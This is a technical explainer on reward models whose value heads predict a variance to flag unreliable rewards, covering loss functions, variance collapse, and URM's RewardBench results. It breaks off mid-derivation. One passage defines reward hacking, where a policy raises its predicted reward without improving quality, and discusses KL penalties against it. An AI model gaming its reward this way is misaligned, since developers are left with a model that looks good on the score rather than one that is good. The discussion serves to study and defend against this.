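# Uncertainty-aware value heads for reward models: using predictive variance to flag unreliable rewards

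## Reward models, value heads and what a single score leaves out

A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers train it on human or AI judgements, then use its scores to improve a language model by keeping the highest-scoring of several responses or training the language model to produce responses that score well. The score comes from a value head, a small output layer on top of a language model. In most reward models, the value head returns one number, with no estimate of how reliable it is.

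An uncertainty-aware value head, also called a probabilistic value head, returns the parameters of a distribution over rewards, usually a mean and a variance. The term became common with *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024). The variance for a given prompt and response is called the predictive variance. The hope is that a large predictive variance marks a reward that is more likely to be wrong, so that users of the scores can flag it and handle it differently.

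### From judgements to a score

Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Most people would struggle to define a good summary, and paying them to write ideal ones is expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that choosing the better of two candidates is often much easier.

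Summarisation was one of the early successes of reward models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed hired labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They gathered about 65,000 comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already summarise posts, added a randomly initialised linear layer with a single output, and trained the result to predict the labellers' choices. They then trained another copy of the summariser, the policy, to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

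The linear layer is the value head, and it is very simple. A language model turns text into a long vector of numbers at each token (a word or a piece of one). The vector at the last token, the last hidden state, can draw on the whole prompt and response. In the standard design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in code, the head multiplies each entry of that vector by a learned weight and adds up the results:

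$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h$ the last hidden state and $w$ the weights. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, $h$ has 4,096 entries, so the head adds about 4,096 weights to 7 billion. Nearly all the computation behind the score happens in the language model. A second output for the variance adds only another 4,096 weights, which is a large part of the appeal of probabilistic heads.

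Comparisons give the head no target number to aim at, since a labeller reports only which response is better. The Bradley-Terry model fills the gap with a rule that links rewards to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. If their rewards are 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so raters should choose $y_1$ in about 73 out of 100 comparisons. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater chose $y_1$ and 1.31 if the rater chose $y_2$. Training reduces the average loss by raising the rewards of chosen responses and lowering those of rejected ones.

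Rewards of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same 73%. Only differences between rewards affect the fit, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale, which may even differ from prompt to prompt. A Bradley-Terry reward of 3.0 on a cooking question may not indicate the same quality as a reward of 3.0 on a tax law question.

### How the scores guide selection and training

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest use of a reward model and does not change the language model. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

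Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy, making responses more likely when they earn more reward than expected and less likely when they earn less. It clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. A separate learned network, the value function, predicts the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An error in one response's reward therefore shifts the training signal for every other response in the group.

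Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. When developers run DPO in rounds, they use a reward model to sort the policy's new responses into chosen and rejected.

The term "value head" can be confusing because programmers often also use it for the small output layer of PPO's value function. That layer predicts, at every token of a response, how much reward is still to come, and developers keep updating it as the policy changes. A reward model's value head scores the finished response, and its weights normally stay fixed while the policy trains.

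All of these methods favour responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is mistaken about it. Reward hacking means raising the predicted reward without raising the quality it stands for. The usual defence is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from the model it started from. Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy on

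$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the fraction compares how likely the response is under the current policy and under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the cost. The penalty encourages variety in the policy's output, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model saw in training. It is a blunt tool, though. It charges for distance from the starting model whether or not the reward model is reliable at that distance, and a reward that is badly wrong for an ordinary-looking response goes through at almost no cost. A measure of doubt attached to each reward could, if it worked, be more selective.

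### HelpSteer 2 and RewardBench

Lou and colleagues trained their probabilistic head on HelpSteer 2 and tested it on RewardBench, two public datasets that are important for judging uncertainty measures.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides numerical ratings that the value head can be trained to predict. The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Annotators scored every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points.

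The raters did not agree especially well at first. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 in the finished dataset, while coherence reached only 0.43. Clearer guidelines account for some of the rise. Much of the rest must come from deletion, because the team kept the three ratings that agreed best, then dropped any prompt for which the helpfulness ratings of either response still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Across all stages, filtering removed about half of all annotations. This is reasonable for training a head that returns one number, but it handicaps a head that should learn how much people disagree, because it removes the strongest disagreements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of those disagreements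 reflect personal preference rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. It has 358 prompts in ordinary chat, 456 in a harder chat category full of trick questions, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. A reward model passes an item if it gives the chosen response the higher reward, so guessing earns 50%. Accuracy on older preference test sets had a ceiling of 60 to 70% because their annotators often disagreed. Lambert and colleagues therefore looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact. As a result, RewardBench mostly detects mistakes by the reward model and is of little use for evaluating it on questions where sensible people differ. Its accuracy score also doesn't take into account any variance a model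 reports.

Wang and colleagues filtered prompts containing program code out of HelpSteer 2 because their annotators were not programmers, but 984 of the RewardBench items are programming problems. A head trained only on HelpSteer 2 ratings has to judge those items after seeing almost no rated examples of code, although the underlying language model may know a lot about programming.

RewardBench has also become too easy to separate the best models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with 1,865 harder prompts, most with one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5% on the old benchmark and 73.1% on the new one. Work on probabilistic heads often reports results above 90% on the original, but a model with such a score can still give many wrong rewards.

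### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward can be uncertain because people disagree about the response. This spread in the judgements themselves is called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, some readers like a long, careful answer and others want two lines. Even the researchers in the summarisation project, who had written the instructions, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Collecting more ratings would give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but it would not reduce the disagreement.

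Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited training, and more data could reduce it. In the programming problems, for example, expert raters might all agree that a function has a bug, but a reward model that has seen few rated programs could still have little basis for a score.

Some researchers use the gap between two responses' rewards as an uncertainty signal, since nearly equal rewards give a Bradley-Terry probability near 50%. But the gap describes the pair and cannot show which of the two rewards is unreliable. It can also be equally small whether two familiar responses are equally good or the model cannot judge either one. A large gap can be misleading too, because a reward model can be wrong by a wide margin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, accordingly distinguishes uncertainty about a preference from uncertainty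 about a reward.

With several probabilistic heads that developers have trained separately (an ensemble), there is a standard way to divide the total. Each head $k$ gives a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ for the same response. If every head counts equally, the law of total variance gives

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2}_{\text{average variance within heads}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the heads' means}}$$

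where $K$ is the number of heads and $\bar\mu$ is the average of their means. The usual reading takes the average variance within heads as aleatoric and the variance of their means as epistemic.

Suppose three heads have means of 2.0, 2.2 and 5.0 and variances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The average variance within heads is 0.5. The means average 3.07, and their squared distances from that average are 1.14, 0.75 and 3.74, which average about 1.88. The total variance is therefore 2.38, and almost four fifths of it comes from disagreement between the heads. A reader who saw only the three variances would think the reward fairly reliable. Nearly all the disagreement is due to the head with a mean of 5.0, since the variance of the other two means is only 0.01.

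Published variances can differ because papers divide the sum of squared distances by different numbers. *RewardUQ* divides by $K-1$ instead of $K$, the usual correction when a few heads are treated as a sample of the many that could have been trained. With three heads, this changes the variance from 1.88 to 2.81, so a threshold set using one divisor does not apply to variances computed with the other.

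Lou and colleagues note that the two kinds of uncertainty are usually hard to tell apart. A head trained on too little data can predict the wrong variance as well as the wrong mean, and then the part of the sum meant to measure disagreement among raters also reflects the lack of data.

### Two responses to one prompt

Suppose a reward model with a probabilistic head scores two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets a mean of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and response B gets a mean of 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

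A scalar head with the same means would output 3.0 for A and 3.6 for B, so best-of-n sampling would return B. A developer building DPO pairs would mark B as chosen and A as rejected, and PPO or GRPO would push the policy harder towards B. The developer could not tell from the two numbers alone whether both scores were reliable.

The range within one standard deviation of the mean is 2.6 to 3.4 for A and 2.1 to 5.1 for B, so B could plausibly be much better than A or clearly worse.

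If B is flagged, a system using best-of-n sampling could subtract a penalty for the spread and perhaps return A. The developer could also leave the pair out of the DPO data, or send B to human raters to spend the annotation budget where the model is least sure. The sensible choice depends on where the 1.5 comes from. A modest number of ratings might shrink the spread considerably if the model has seen few responses like B, but if raters are split over such responses, more ratings will mostly confirm the split.

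B may still be a good response despite the flag. Its mean is the higher of the two, and a developer who discarded every flagged response would also lose good ones that were unusual.

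## Choosing an output distribution and fitting it to rated responses

The means and standard deviations of responses A and B describe Gaussian distributions, which Lou and colleagues chose for their uncertainty-aware reward model (URM). Other heads output a set of quantiles, or a probability for each possible score. The choice of distribution limits what kinds of rater disagreement a head can represent. The training loss matters at least as much, because one plausible loss drives the variance to zero no matter how much the raters disagree.

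All the heads below learn from ratings, such as the 0 to 4 scores in HelpSteer 2. Comparisons between two responses need a different loss.

### Gaussian, quantile and binned heads

Suppose four people rate a response 4, 4, 3 and 1. The mean rating is 3 and the variance is 1.5.

A Gaussian head describes such ratings with a mean and a standard deviation. URM's head uses the last hidden state to predict the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation for each of the five HelpSteer 2 attributes, which makes ten outputs. Exponentiating the logarithm guarantees a positive standard deviation. A Gaussian is a crude fit to the ratings, since one with mean 3 and variance 1.5 puts about 21% of its probability above 4, the top of the scale. If the ratings were 4, 4, 0 and 0, the matching Gaussian would peak at 2, a score that nobody gave. Its variance of 4 would still indicate strong disagreement,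 though not that the raters had split into two groups. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to flag responses.

A quantile head outputs the values below which given shares of the ratings fall. Each quantile has its own version of the pinball loss. For a rating $y$ and a predicted quantile $q$ at level $\tau$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y,q) = \tau \max(0,\, y-q) + (1-\tau)\max(0,\, q-y)$$

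At $\tau = 0.9$, a prediction one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and a prediction one point too high adds 0.1. Raising $q$ therefore reduces the loss until about 90% of the ratings lie below $q$. For the four ratings above, the loss is lowest at $q = 4$ when $\tau = 0.9$ and at $q = 1$ when $\tau = 0.1$. At $\tau = 0.5$, every value between 3 and 4 gives the same loss, because two ratings lie on each side. Quantiles assume no particular distribution shape, so they can represent a long tail of low ratings as widely spaced lower quantiles and two clusters of ratings as a wide gap between the middle quantiles.

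Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, built a quantile reward model for 19 attributes, including helpfulness, honesty and code readability, from eight public datasets. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3 was kept frozen and supplied the hidden states. For each attribute, Dorka fitted 19 linear layers, one for each quantile from 0.05 to 0.95, on at most 60,000 ratings. That makes 361 separate regressions, but the frozen model processes each response only once. Dorka also trained a gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss to weight the attributes using only the prompt.

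The mean of the resulting distribution scored 91.2 on RewardBench. ArmoRM, a similar model that outputs a single number per attribute, scored 90.8 in Dorka's table. Lou and colleagues list ArmoRM at 90.4, so Dorka's 0.4-point lead is no larger than the gap between ArmoRM's two published scores. The experiments do not show that the quantiles match how real raters disagree, because RewardBench cannot test the shape of a distribution and Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations to future work.

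Separate regressions can also cross, so that the predicted 0.30 quantile is above the 0.35 quantile, which is impossible in any distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines its quantiles to be in increasing order and trains them jointly on the sum of the pinball losses. It uses the median as the reward and the width of an interval between quantiles as the uncertainty, after calibrating the intervals on held-out ratings. A drawback of using the median as the reward is that a dissenting rating may not change it. If three raters give a 4 and one gives a 0, the mean falls to 3 but the median stays at 4, so the 0 can affect only the width.

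A binned head outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of scores. A softmax function turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. If $p_i$ is the probability of the score $z_i$, then

$$\mu = \sum_i p_i z_i, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_i p_i (z_i - \mu)^2$$

Five bins can reproduce the four ratings exactly, with a probability of 0.25 on 1, 0.25 on 3 and 0.5 on 4. The mean is again 3 and the variance 1.5. Bins can also represent raters who split into two groups. The model can't predict a score outside the bins' range, but this is harmless when ratings are on a fixed scale.

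The usual loss for bins is cross-entropy, which for a single rating is the negative logarithm of the probability the head gave to the observed bin. Cross-entropy does not account for the order of the scores, even though a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1, as *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) points out.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, give an example with six categories that combine helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless, which has a reward of 1, and 10% find it neutral and harmless, with a reward of 0.5. Cross-entropy is the same whether a prediction puts that 10% on "not helpful, harmless", with a reward of −1, or on "not helpful, harmful", with a reward of −3.

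Li and colleagues use an optimal-transport loss instead. The loss is the least movement needed to turn the predicted distribution into the observed one, where each move counts as the probability moved times the difference in reward. Moving the 10% from −1 to 0.5 adds 0.15 to the loss, and moving it from −3 to 0.5 adds 0.35. Because these differences depend entirely on the rewards assigned to each category, the loss can't distinguish categories with the same reward. Li and colleagues assign −1 both to unhelpful, harmless responses and to helpful, harmful ones, so the head isn't penalized for confusing the two. They also lacked real crowd data and had a commercial language model produce the labels by playing various personas, so their results are little evidence of how well the head predicts disagreement among people.

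Smoothing the target is another way to make the loss account for the order of the bins. HL-Gauss spreads the probability of each label over neighbouring bins in a bell shape. *Start Classifying* (2026) tests it on PPO's value function, not on a reward model's head. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 14.9% with unsmoothed bins, 15.9% with ordinary squared error and 18.7% with HL-Gauss, so a larger output layer evidently does not help by itself. Smoothing also inflates the variance. A head trained on targets with a smoothing width of 0.5 will predict a variance of about 0.25 even where all raters agree.

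All of these heads take little computation to run. With hidden states of 4,096 entries and five attributes, a Gaussian head has about 41,000 weights, a head with five bins about 102,000, and a head with 19 quantiles about 389,000, compared with 8 billion in the language model. The main constraint is data. Four ratings of a response are enough for a rough estimate of the variance but say almost nothing about the full shape of the distribution, so a head with quantiles or bins has to learn the extra detail from patterns that many similar responses share.

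### Fitting the Gaussian by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood training looks for the mean and variance that make the observed ratings most probable. A Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ gives a rating $y$ the density

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2v}\right)$$

The negative logarithm of the density is the training loss:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\log v + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2v}$$

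A larger variance $v$ reduces how much each error adds to the loss, because $v$ divides the squared error in the last term. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\log v$ counteracts this by growing with $v$. If the variance is fixed, only the squared error can change, so *Stop Regressing* (2024) can treat ordinary squared-error training as likelihood training with a fixed variance.

The best variance for $n$ ratings is the value at which the derivative of the average loss is zero:

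$$\frac{1}{2v} - \frac{1}{2v^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\mu)^2 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\mu)^2$$

The fitted variance is the average squared residual, where a residual is the gap between a rating and the predicted mean. For the ratings 4, 4, 3 and 1 and a mean of 3, the residuals are 1, 1, 0 and −2, so the fitted variance is 1.5. Leaving out the constant, the average loss is 0.70 at a variance of 1.5, 1.15 at 0.5 and 0.92 at 4.5. Understating the variance by a factor of three therefore raises the loss more than overstating it by the same factor.

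In a real head, the equality holds only approximately because the same weights serve every response. Penalties that keep the network simple disturb it further. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023), which studies models whose variance changes with the input, derives how the equality changes when training penalizes abrupt changes in the mean and in the precision (one divided by the variance). The squared residual then equals the variance plus a correction, which is divided by the density of the training data. The penalty can therefore matter most for unusual responses, where a developer most wants the variance to be accurate.

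### One rating per response

The average squared residual measures disagreement among raters only if the predicted mean is correct. Suppose the head predicts 2 for the same four ratings. The residuals are now 2, 2, 1 and −1, and their squares average 2.5. Disagreement still accounts for 1.5, and the error in the mean adds $1^2 = 1$. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \big(\mathbb{E}[y]-\mu\big)^2$$

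A developer can compute the disagreement directly and subtract it when a response has four ratings, but not when it has only one. A single rating of 1 against a predicted mean of 3 gives a squared residual of 4, whether the rater was unusually harsh or everyone would have given a 1. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the variance output as absorbing the whole residual error and treating it as aleatoric.

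Several people rated each response in HelpSteer 2, but the loss used to train URM has only one label per attribute. By pooling similar responses, the head can still learn that a certain kind of response has widely scattered labels. However, the variance it predicts, which Lou and colleagues call aleatoric, mixes disagreement among raters with the head's own misfit. Heads that predict bins or quantiles have the same limitation. The model in *Z-Reward* (2026) predicts probabilities over score bins for images and usually has one human score per image to learn from. The paper therefore presents the distribution as the model's own uncertainty across neighbouring bins, not as a measured spread of annotators' scores.

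The mixture may not matter much for flagging, since both causes can make a reward unreliable, but it matters more when a developer is deciding whether to collect more ratings.

A network that memorises its training data makes the opposite error. If it reproduces each response's only rating exactly, the residuals and fitted variances fall to zero, even where other raters would have disagreed strongly. Jordahn and colleagues found that many existing methods worked well on several kinds of data when they trained the networks until the mean converged and then recalibrated the variances on held-out data. Without held-out data, the variances shrank to near zero. A language model with 8 billion parameters could easily memorise the roughly 21,000 rated responses in HelpSteer 2. Lou and colleagues train for only one pass over the data, which reduces the risk, but checking the variances on held-out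 ratings would still be worthwhile.

### Weak gradients and their remedies

Likelihood training can also make the mean less accurate. The gradient that corrects the mean is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{v}$$

Suppose the predicted means for two responses are both 2 points too high, with a variance of 0.25 for the first and 4 for the second. Their gradients are 8 and 0.5, so the second response contributes one sixteenth as much to the correction. This weighting is sensible when the variance reflects real disagreement, because noisy ratings carry less information. But the variance may be high only because the network has not yet learned to score that kind of response, in which case it slows the learning that would have reduced it.

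*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) demonstrates the fault on a sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained with squared error fitted the curve in about 100,000 updates, but one trained with the Gaussian likelihood still fitted it poorly after 10 million. On a simulated task about sliding objects, the likelihood-trained network fitted the easy examples very accurately and predicted high variances for a group of hard ones, which mattered most because they contained the physical interactions. A reward model could fail similarly on a rare but important kind of response. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) analyses the same weak gradients in regression problems where some target values are scarce.

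The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose, beta-NLL, multiplies the loss of each example by $v^\beta$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The gradient on the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu - y}{v^{\,1-\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary likelihood, and with $\beta = 1$ the mean has the same gradient as under squared error. At $\beta = 0.5$, which Seitzer and colleagues recommend, the two gradients in the example are 4 and 1 instead of 8 and 0.5. On the sliding task, this setting reduced the typical error of the mean from 0.0192 to 0.0064, slightly below the 0.0068 from squared error. Across 12 standard regression datasets, however, squared error was always among the most accurate methods, while beta-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$ was among them on seven datasets and the ordinary likelihood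 on five.

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, object that even with $\beta = 1$ the variance can harm the mean, because its gradient changes the layers that the two outputs share. In a reward model those layers are the entire language model. Stirn and colleagues multiply the gradient on the mean by the variance, which cancels the likelihood's division by the variance, and they stop the variance's gradient before it reaches the shared layers. The mean then trains exactly as it would if the network had no variance output.

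The protection also stops the shared layers from learning anything specifically for the variance. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that a network trained only on the mean may discard information needed to predict the variance. In a reward model, for instance, a divisive topic could greatly increase the spread of ratings without changing their average. On several properties in their molecular dataset, the method of Stirn and colleagues gave a worse likelihood than using a single variance for all inputs.

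Jordahn and colleagues instead train the mean in the usual way, freeze the network so that the mean stays the same, and then fit a linear variance head on held-out data. The head takes hidden states from several layers as input, since earlier layers may keep information that the last one has lost. This method gave the best likelihood on most of the molecular properties, although beta-NLL did better on one. It could be useful for reward models because it would add a variance to an existing scalar model without retraining it. The experiments included molecules and other kinds of data but no reward models.

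Immer and colleagues propose another remedy, in which the network predicts $\mu/v$ and $-1/(2v)$ instead of the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. For a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.5, these are 2 and −1/3. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) adopts this form because training a mean and a variance together is often unstable.

Fitting a variance does not always hurt the mean. Jordahn and colleagues generally did not observe these optimisation problems in their experiments. In forecasting, *Halo* (2026) reports better point forecasts from networks that also learn a variance; its Gaussian version uses beta-NLL. Developers can check whether the mean suffers by training a second model on the same data without the variance output and comparing the accuracy of the two models' means.

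### Why regressing a sampled reward removes the variance

Lou and colleagues trained URM in two ways. URM-MLE maximises the Gaussian likelihood of the labels. URM-Reg samples a reward from the predicted distribution and minimises the squared error between the sample and the label. They write the sample as $r = \mu + \alpha\sigma$ so that gradients reach both the predicted mean $\mu$ and the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$, where $\alpha$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian.

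The procedure uses the whole distribution, so it looks like a reasonable way to train one. Averaging over the draws shows the problem:

$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[(\mu + \alpha\sigma - y)^2\big] = (\mu-y)^2 + 2\sigma(\mu-y)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2] = (\mu-y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The middle term vanishes because $\alpha$ has mean 0, and $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2]$ is 1, so the expected loss is the squared error plus the variance. The variance term does not depend on the ratings, so the loss is lowest at zero variance for every response. For the ratings 4, 4, 3 and 1 with a mean of 3, the expected loss is 3.0 at the correct variance of 1.5 and only 1.5 at a variance of zero. The Gaussian likelihood avoids this problem because it divides the squared error by the variance, so the loss rises steeply as the variance shrinks wherever residuals remain.

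Lou and colleagues reached the same conclusion in an appendix and observed the collapse in practice. Under regression, the predicted spread shrank to about 0.01, while URM-MLE kept a reasonable variance for all attributes. They suggest that the remaining spread indicates how familiar the model is with an input. That is possible, because training may reduce the variance most for inputs that resemble many training examples. But the loss doesn't tie the size of the spread to the errors of the mean, and longer training would shrink the spread further.

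### URM's scores on RewardBench

Lou and colleagues compared the training methods on RewardBench, starting from two existing 8-billion-parameter reward models. The deterministic head outputs one number per attribute and learns by ordinary regression.

| Version | Skywork base | Fsfairx base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before URM training | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Deterministic head | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
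| URM-Reg (regression on sampled rewards) | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 89.9 ± 0.2 |
| URM-MLE (Gaussian likelihood) | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 87.6 ± 0.4 |

Most of the improvement on the Fsfairx base comes from training on HelpSteer 2, since the deterministic head alone gains 3.9 points. The Skywork base had already been trained on HelpSteer 2, and only URM-Reg scores higher than that base.

The variance collapses in the best-scoring version. Lou and colleagues use URM-MLE for their experiments on uncertainty because it models the distribution better. The score of 92.9 therefore comes from a different model than the evidence about uncertainty. URM-MLE, which has the usable variance, scores below the deterministic head on both base models. The table does not support the claim that learning a distribution of preferences makes a reward model more accurate.

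Lou and colleagues think URM-Reg leads because the random draws make the model more robust. But their implementation of URM-Reg also merges two models, averaging the weights from two training runs with different random seeds, while URM-MLE is a single model (Appendix C.1). In their tests, merging helped URM-Reg considerably and the deterministic model slightly, but made URM-MLE worse. The 1.6-point gap between URM-Reg and the deterministic head on the Fsfairx base may therefore come partly from merging.

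The weak-gradient fault could explain URM-MLE's lower scores, although they are only 0.3 and 0.7 points below the deterministic head's. Lou and colleagues instead suggest that HelpSteer 2 is clean enough for plain regression to work well, and they expect the likelihood version to do better on messier data. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but training URM-MLE with beta-NLL would be a simple test of the first.

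The Skywork results also have a contamination problem. The maintainers of RewardBench found that its test items overlap with version 0.1 of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a dataset of preference pairs that Lou and colleagues used to train the gating layer that weights the attributes in their Skywork-based model. Lou and colleagues report that removing the layer makes little difference, with scores of 95.5 for chat, 86.4 for hard chat, 90.9 for safety and 97.6 for reasoning. These average 92.6, compared with 92.9 with the gating layer and 92.5 for the base model, so the gain over the base model falls from 0.4 points to 0.1. Some contamination may remain even without the layer, because the developers of the Skywork base model also released the dataset. The Fsfairx version has fixed attribute weights and no gating layer, so its results are the better evidence.

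The Skywork base scored far lower on the harder RewardBench 2 than on the older benchmark, so a lead of a few tenths of a point there is a poor guide to which head would do better on RewardBench 2.

The public checkpoint, LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* on Hugging Face, is a version trained by regression. According to its page, the head learns by regressing sampled scores on HelpSteer 2 labels, and the gating layer was trained on version 0.1 of the Skywork dataset. The page shows about 62,000 downloads in a month. Its example code prints only the final reward, which is 2.3 for a response that gives the wrong range for a sigmoid function and 12.4 for one that gives the right range. The rewards may be useful, but the variances are likely to be very small and uncalibrated.

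*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a study of 23 languages, includes the variance of URM's Gaussian head among its measures of uncertainty. If the study used the public checkpoint, that measure came from a head whose training drives the variance towards zero. A developer who wants to flag unreliable rewards with a URM would need to train the likelihood version.

### From five variances to one

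URM predicts five attribute scores and combines them into a reward with a weighted sum. For the uncertainty of the reward, Lou and colleagues add up the five attribute variances without weights. The variance of the weighted sum is different. If the attributes are independent, as Lou and colleagues assume, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i R_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i^2 v_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$, $R_i$ its score and $v_i$ its variance. Suppose a reward gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and verbosity a weight of 0.1, with variances of 0.2 and 2.0. The unweighted sum is 2.2. The variance of the reward is $0.81 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 2.0 = 0.182$, about a twelfth as much. The model is very unsure about verbosity, but verbosity hardly affects the reward.

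The two measures can rank responses differently, so a developer can't always correct for the difference by adjusting the threshold. Suppose another response has a variance of 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for verbosity. Its unweighted sum is 1.5, so it looks safer than the response with 2.2, but the variance of its reward is 0.815, more than four times that of the other response. Filtering by the unweighted sum would therefore remove the response with the more certain reward first. With a gating layer, the weights also change from prompt to prompt, so the variance has to be calculated with the weights for the prompt in question.

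The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A factually wrong answer is seldom helpful, so errors in helpfulness and correctness are probably correlated. For two attributes with correlation $\rho$, the variance of the reward has an extra term, $2 w_1 w_2 \rho \sqrt{v_1 v_2}$. In the example where the variance was 0.182, a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 0.239, and a perfect correlation to 0.296. URM's head does not estimate $\rho$, because it outputs a variance for each attribute but no covariance. If the weights are fixed in advance, a developer can avoid the problem by combining the attribute ratings into one weighted score before training and fitting a single Gaussian to it. The variance of that Gaussian then includes the effect of the correlations.

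Dorka combines attributes by taking the weighted sum of their quantiles at each level. This in effect assumes that all attributes rise and fall together, which for Gaussians gives the 0.296 in the example. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but a mixture would behave differently. Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for readability and 0.8 for correctness with no uncertainty, and the weights are equal. A mixture would have two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, but the weighted quantiles all equal 0.5, so the output is a single score with no spread. This is appropriate for measuring only how certain the combined reward is, but it hides the conflict between the two attributes.

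## Learning a variance from pairwise comparisons

Most preference data record only which of two responses was preferred, without rating either one. A probabilistic head has to learn four numbers, a mean and a variance for each response, from that single comparison.

URM avoids the difficulty by learning from ratings. Lou and colleagues use comparisons only to train the gating layer, with the head frozen, so the preference pairs never change the variances. In the first version of their paper, they justify using ratings with a short proof that the Bradley-Terry loss cannot train a variance. The proof contains a mistake, but its conclusion still holds for the loss they analysed, for a different reason. A small change to that loss gives the variance a usable gradient.

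### The sampled Bradley-Terry loss

The proof samples a reward for each response in the same way as URM-Reg:

$$r_w = \mu_w + \alpha_w s_w, \qquad r_l = \mu_l + \alpha_l s_l$$

Here $w$ marks the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one, $s$ is the predicted standard deviation, and the two draws $\alpha$ are independent. The loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ over the draws. URM's head outputs the logarithm of the standard deviation, so the relevant gradient is

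$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \log s_w} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_w\, s_w\,\big(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big)\big]$$

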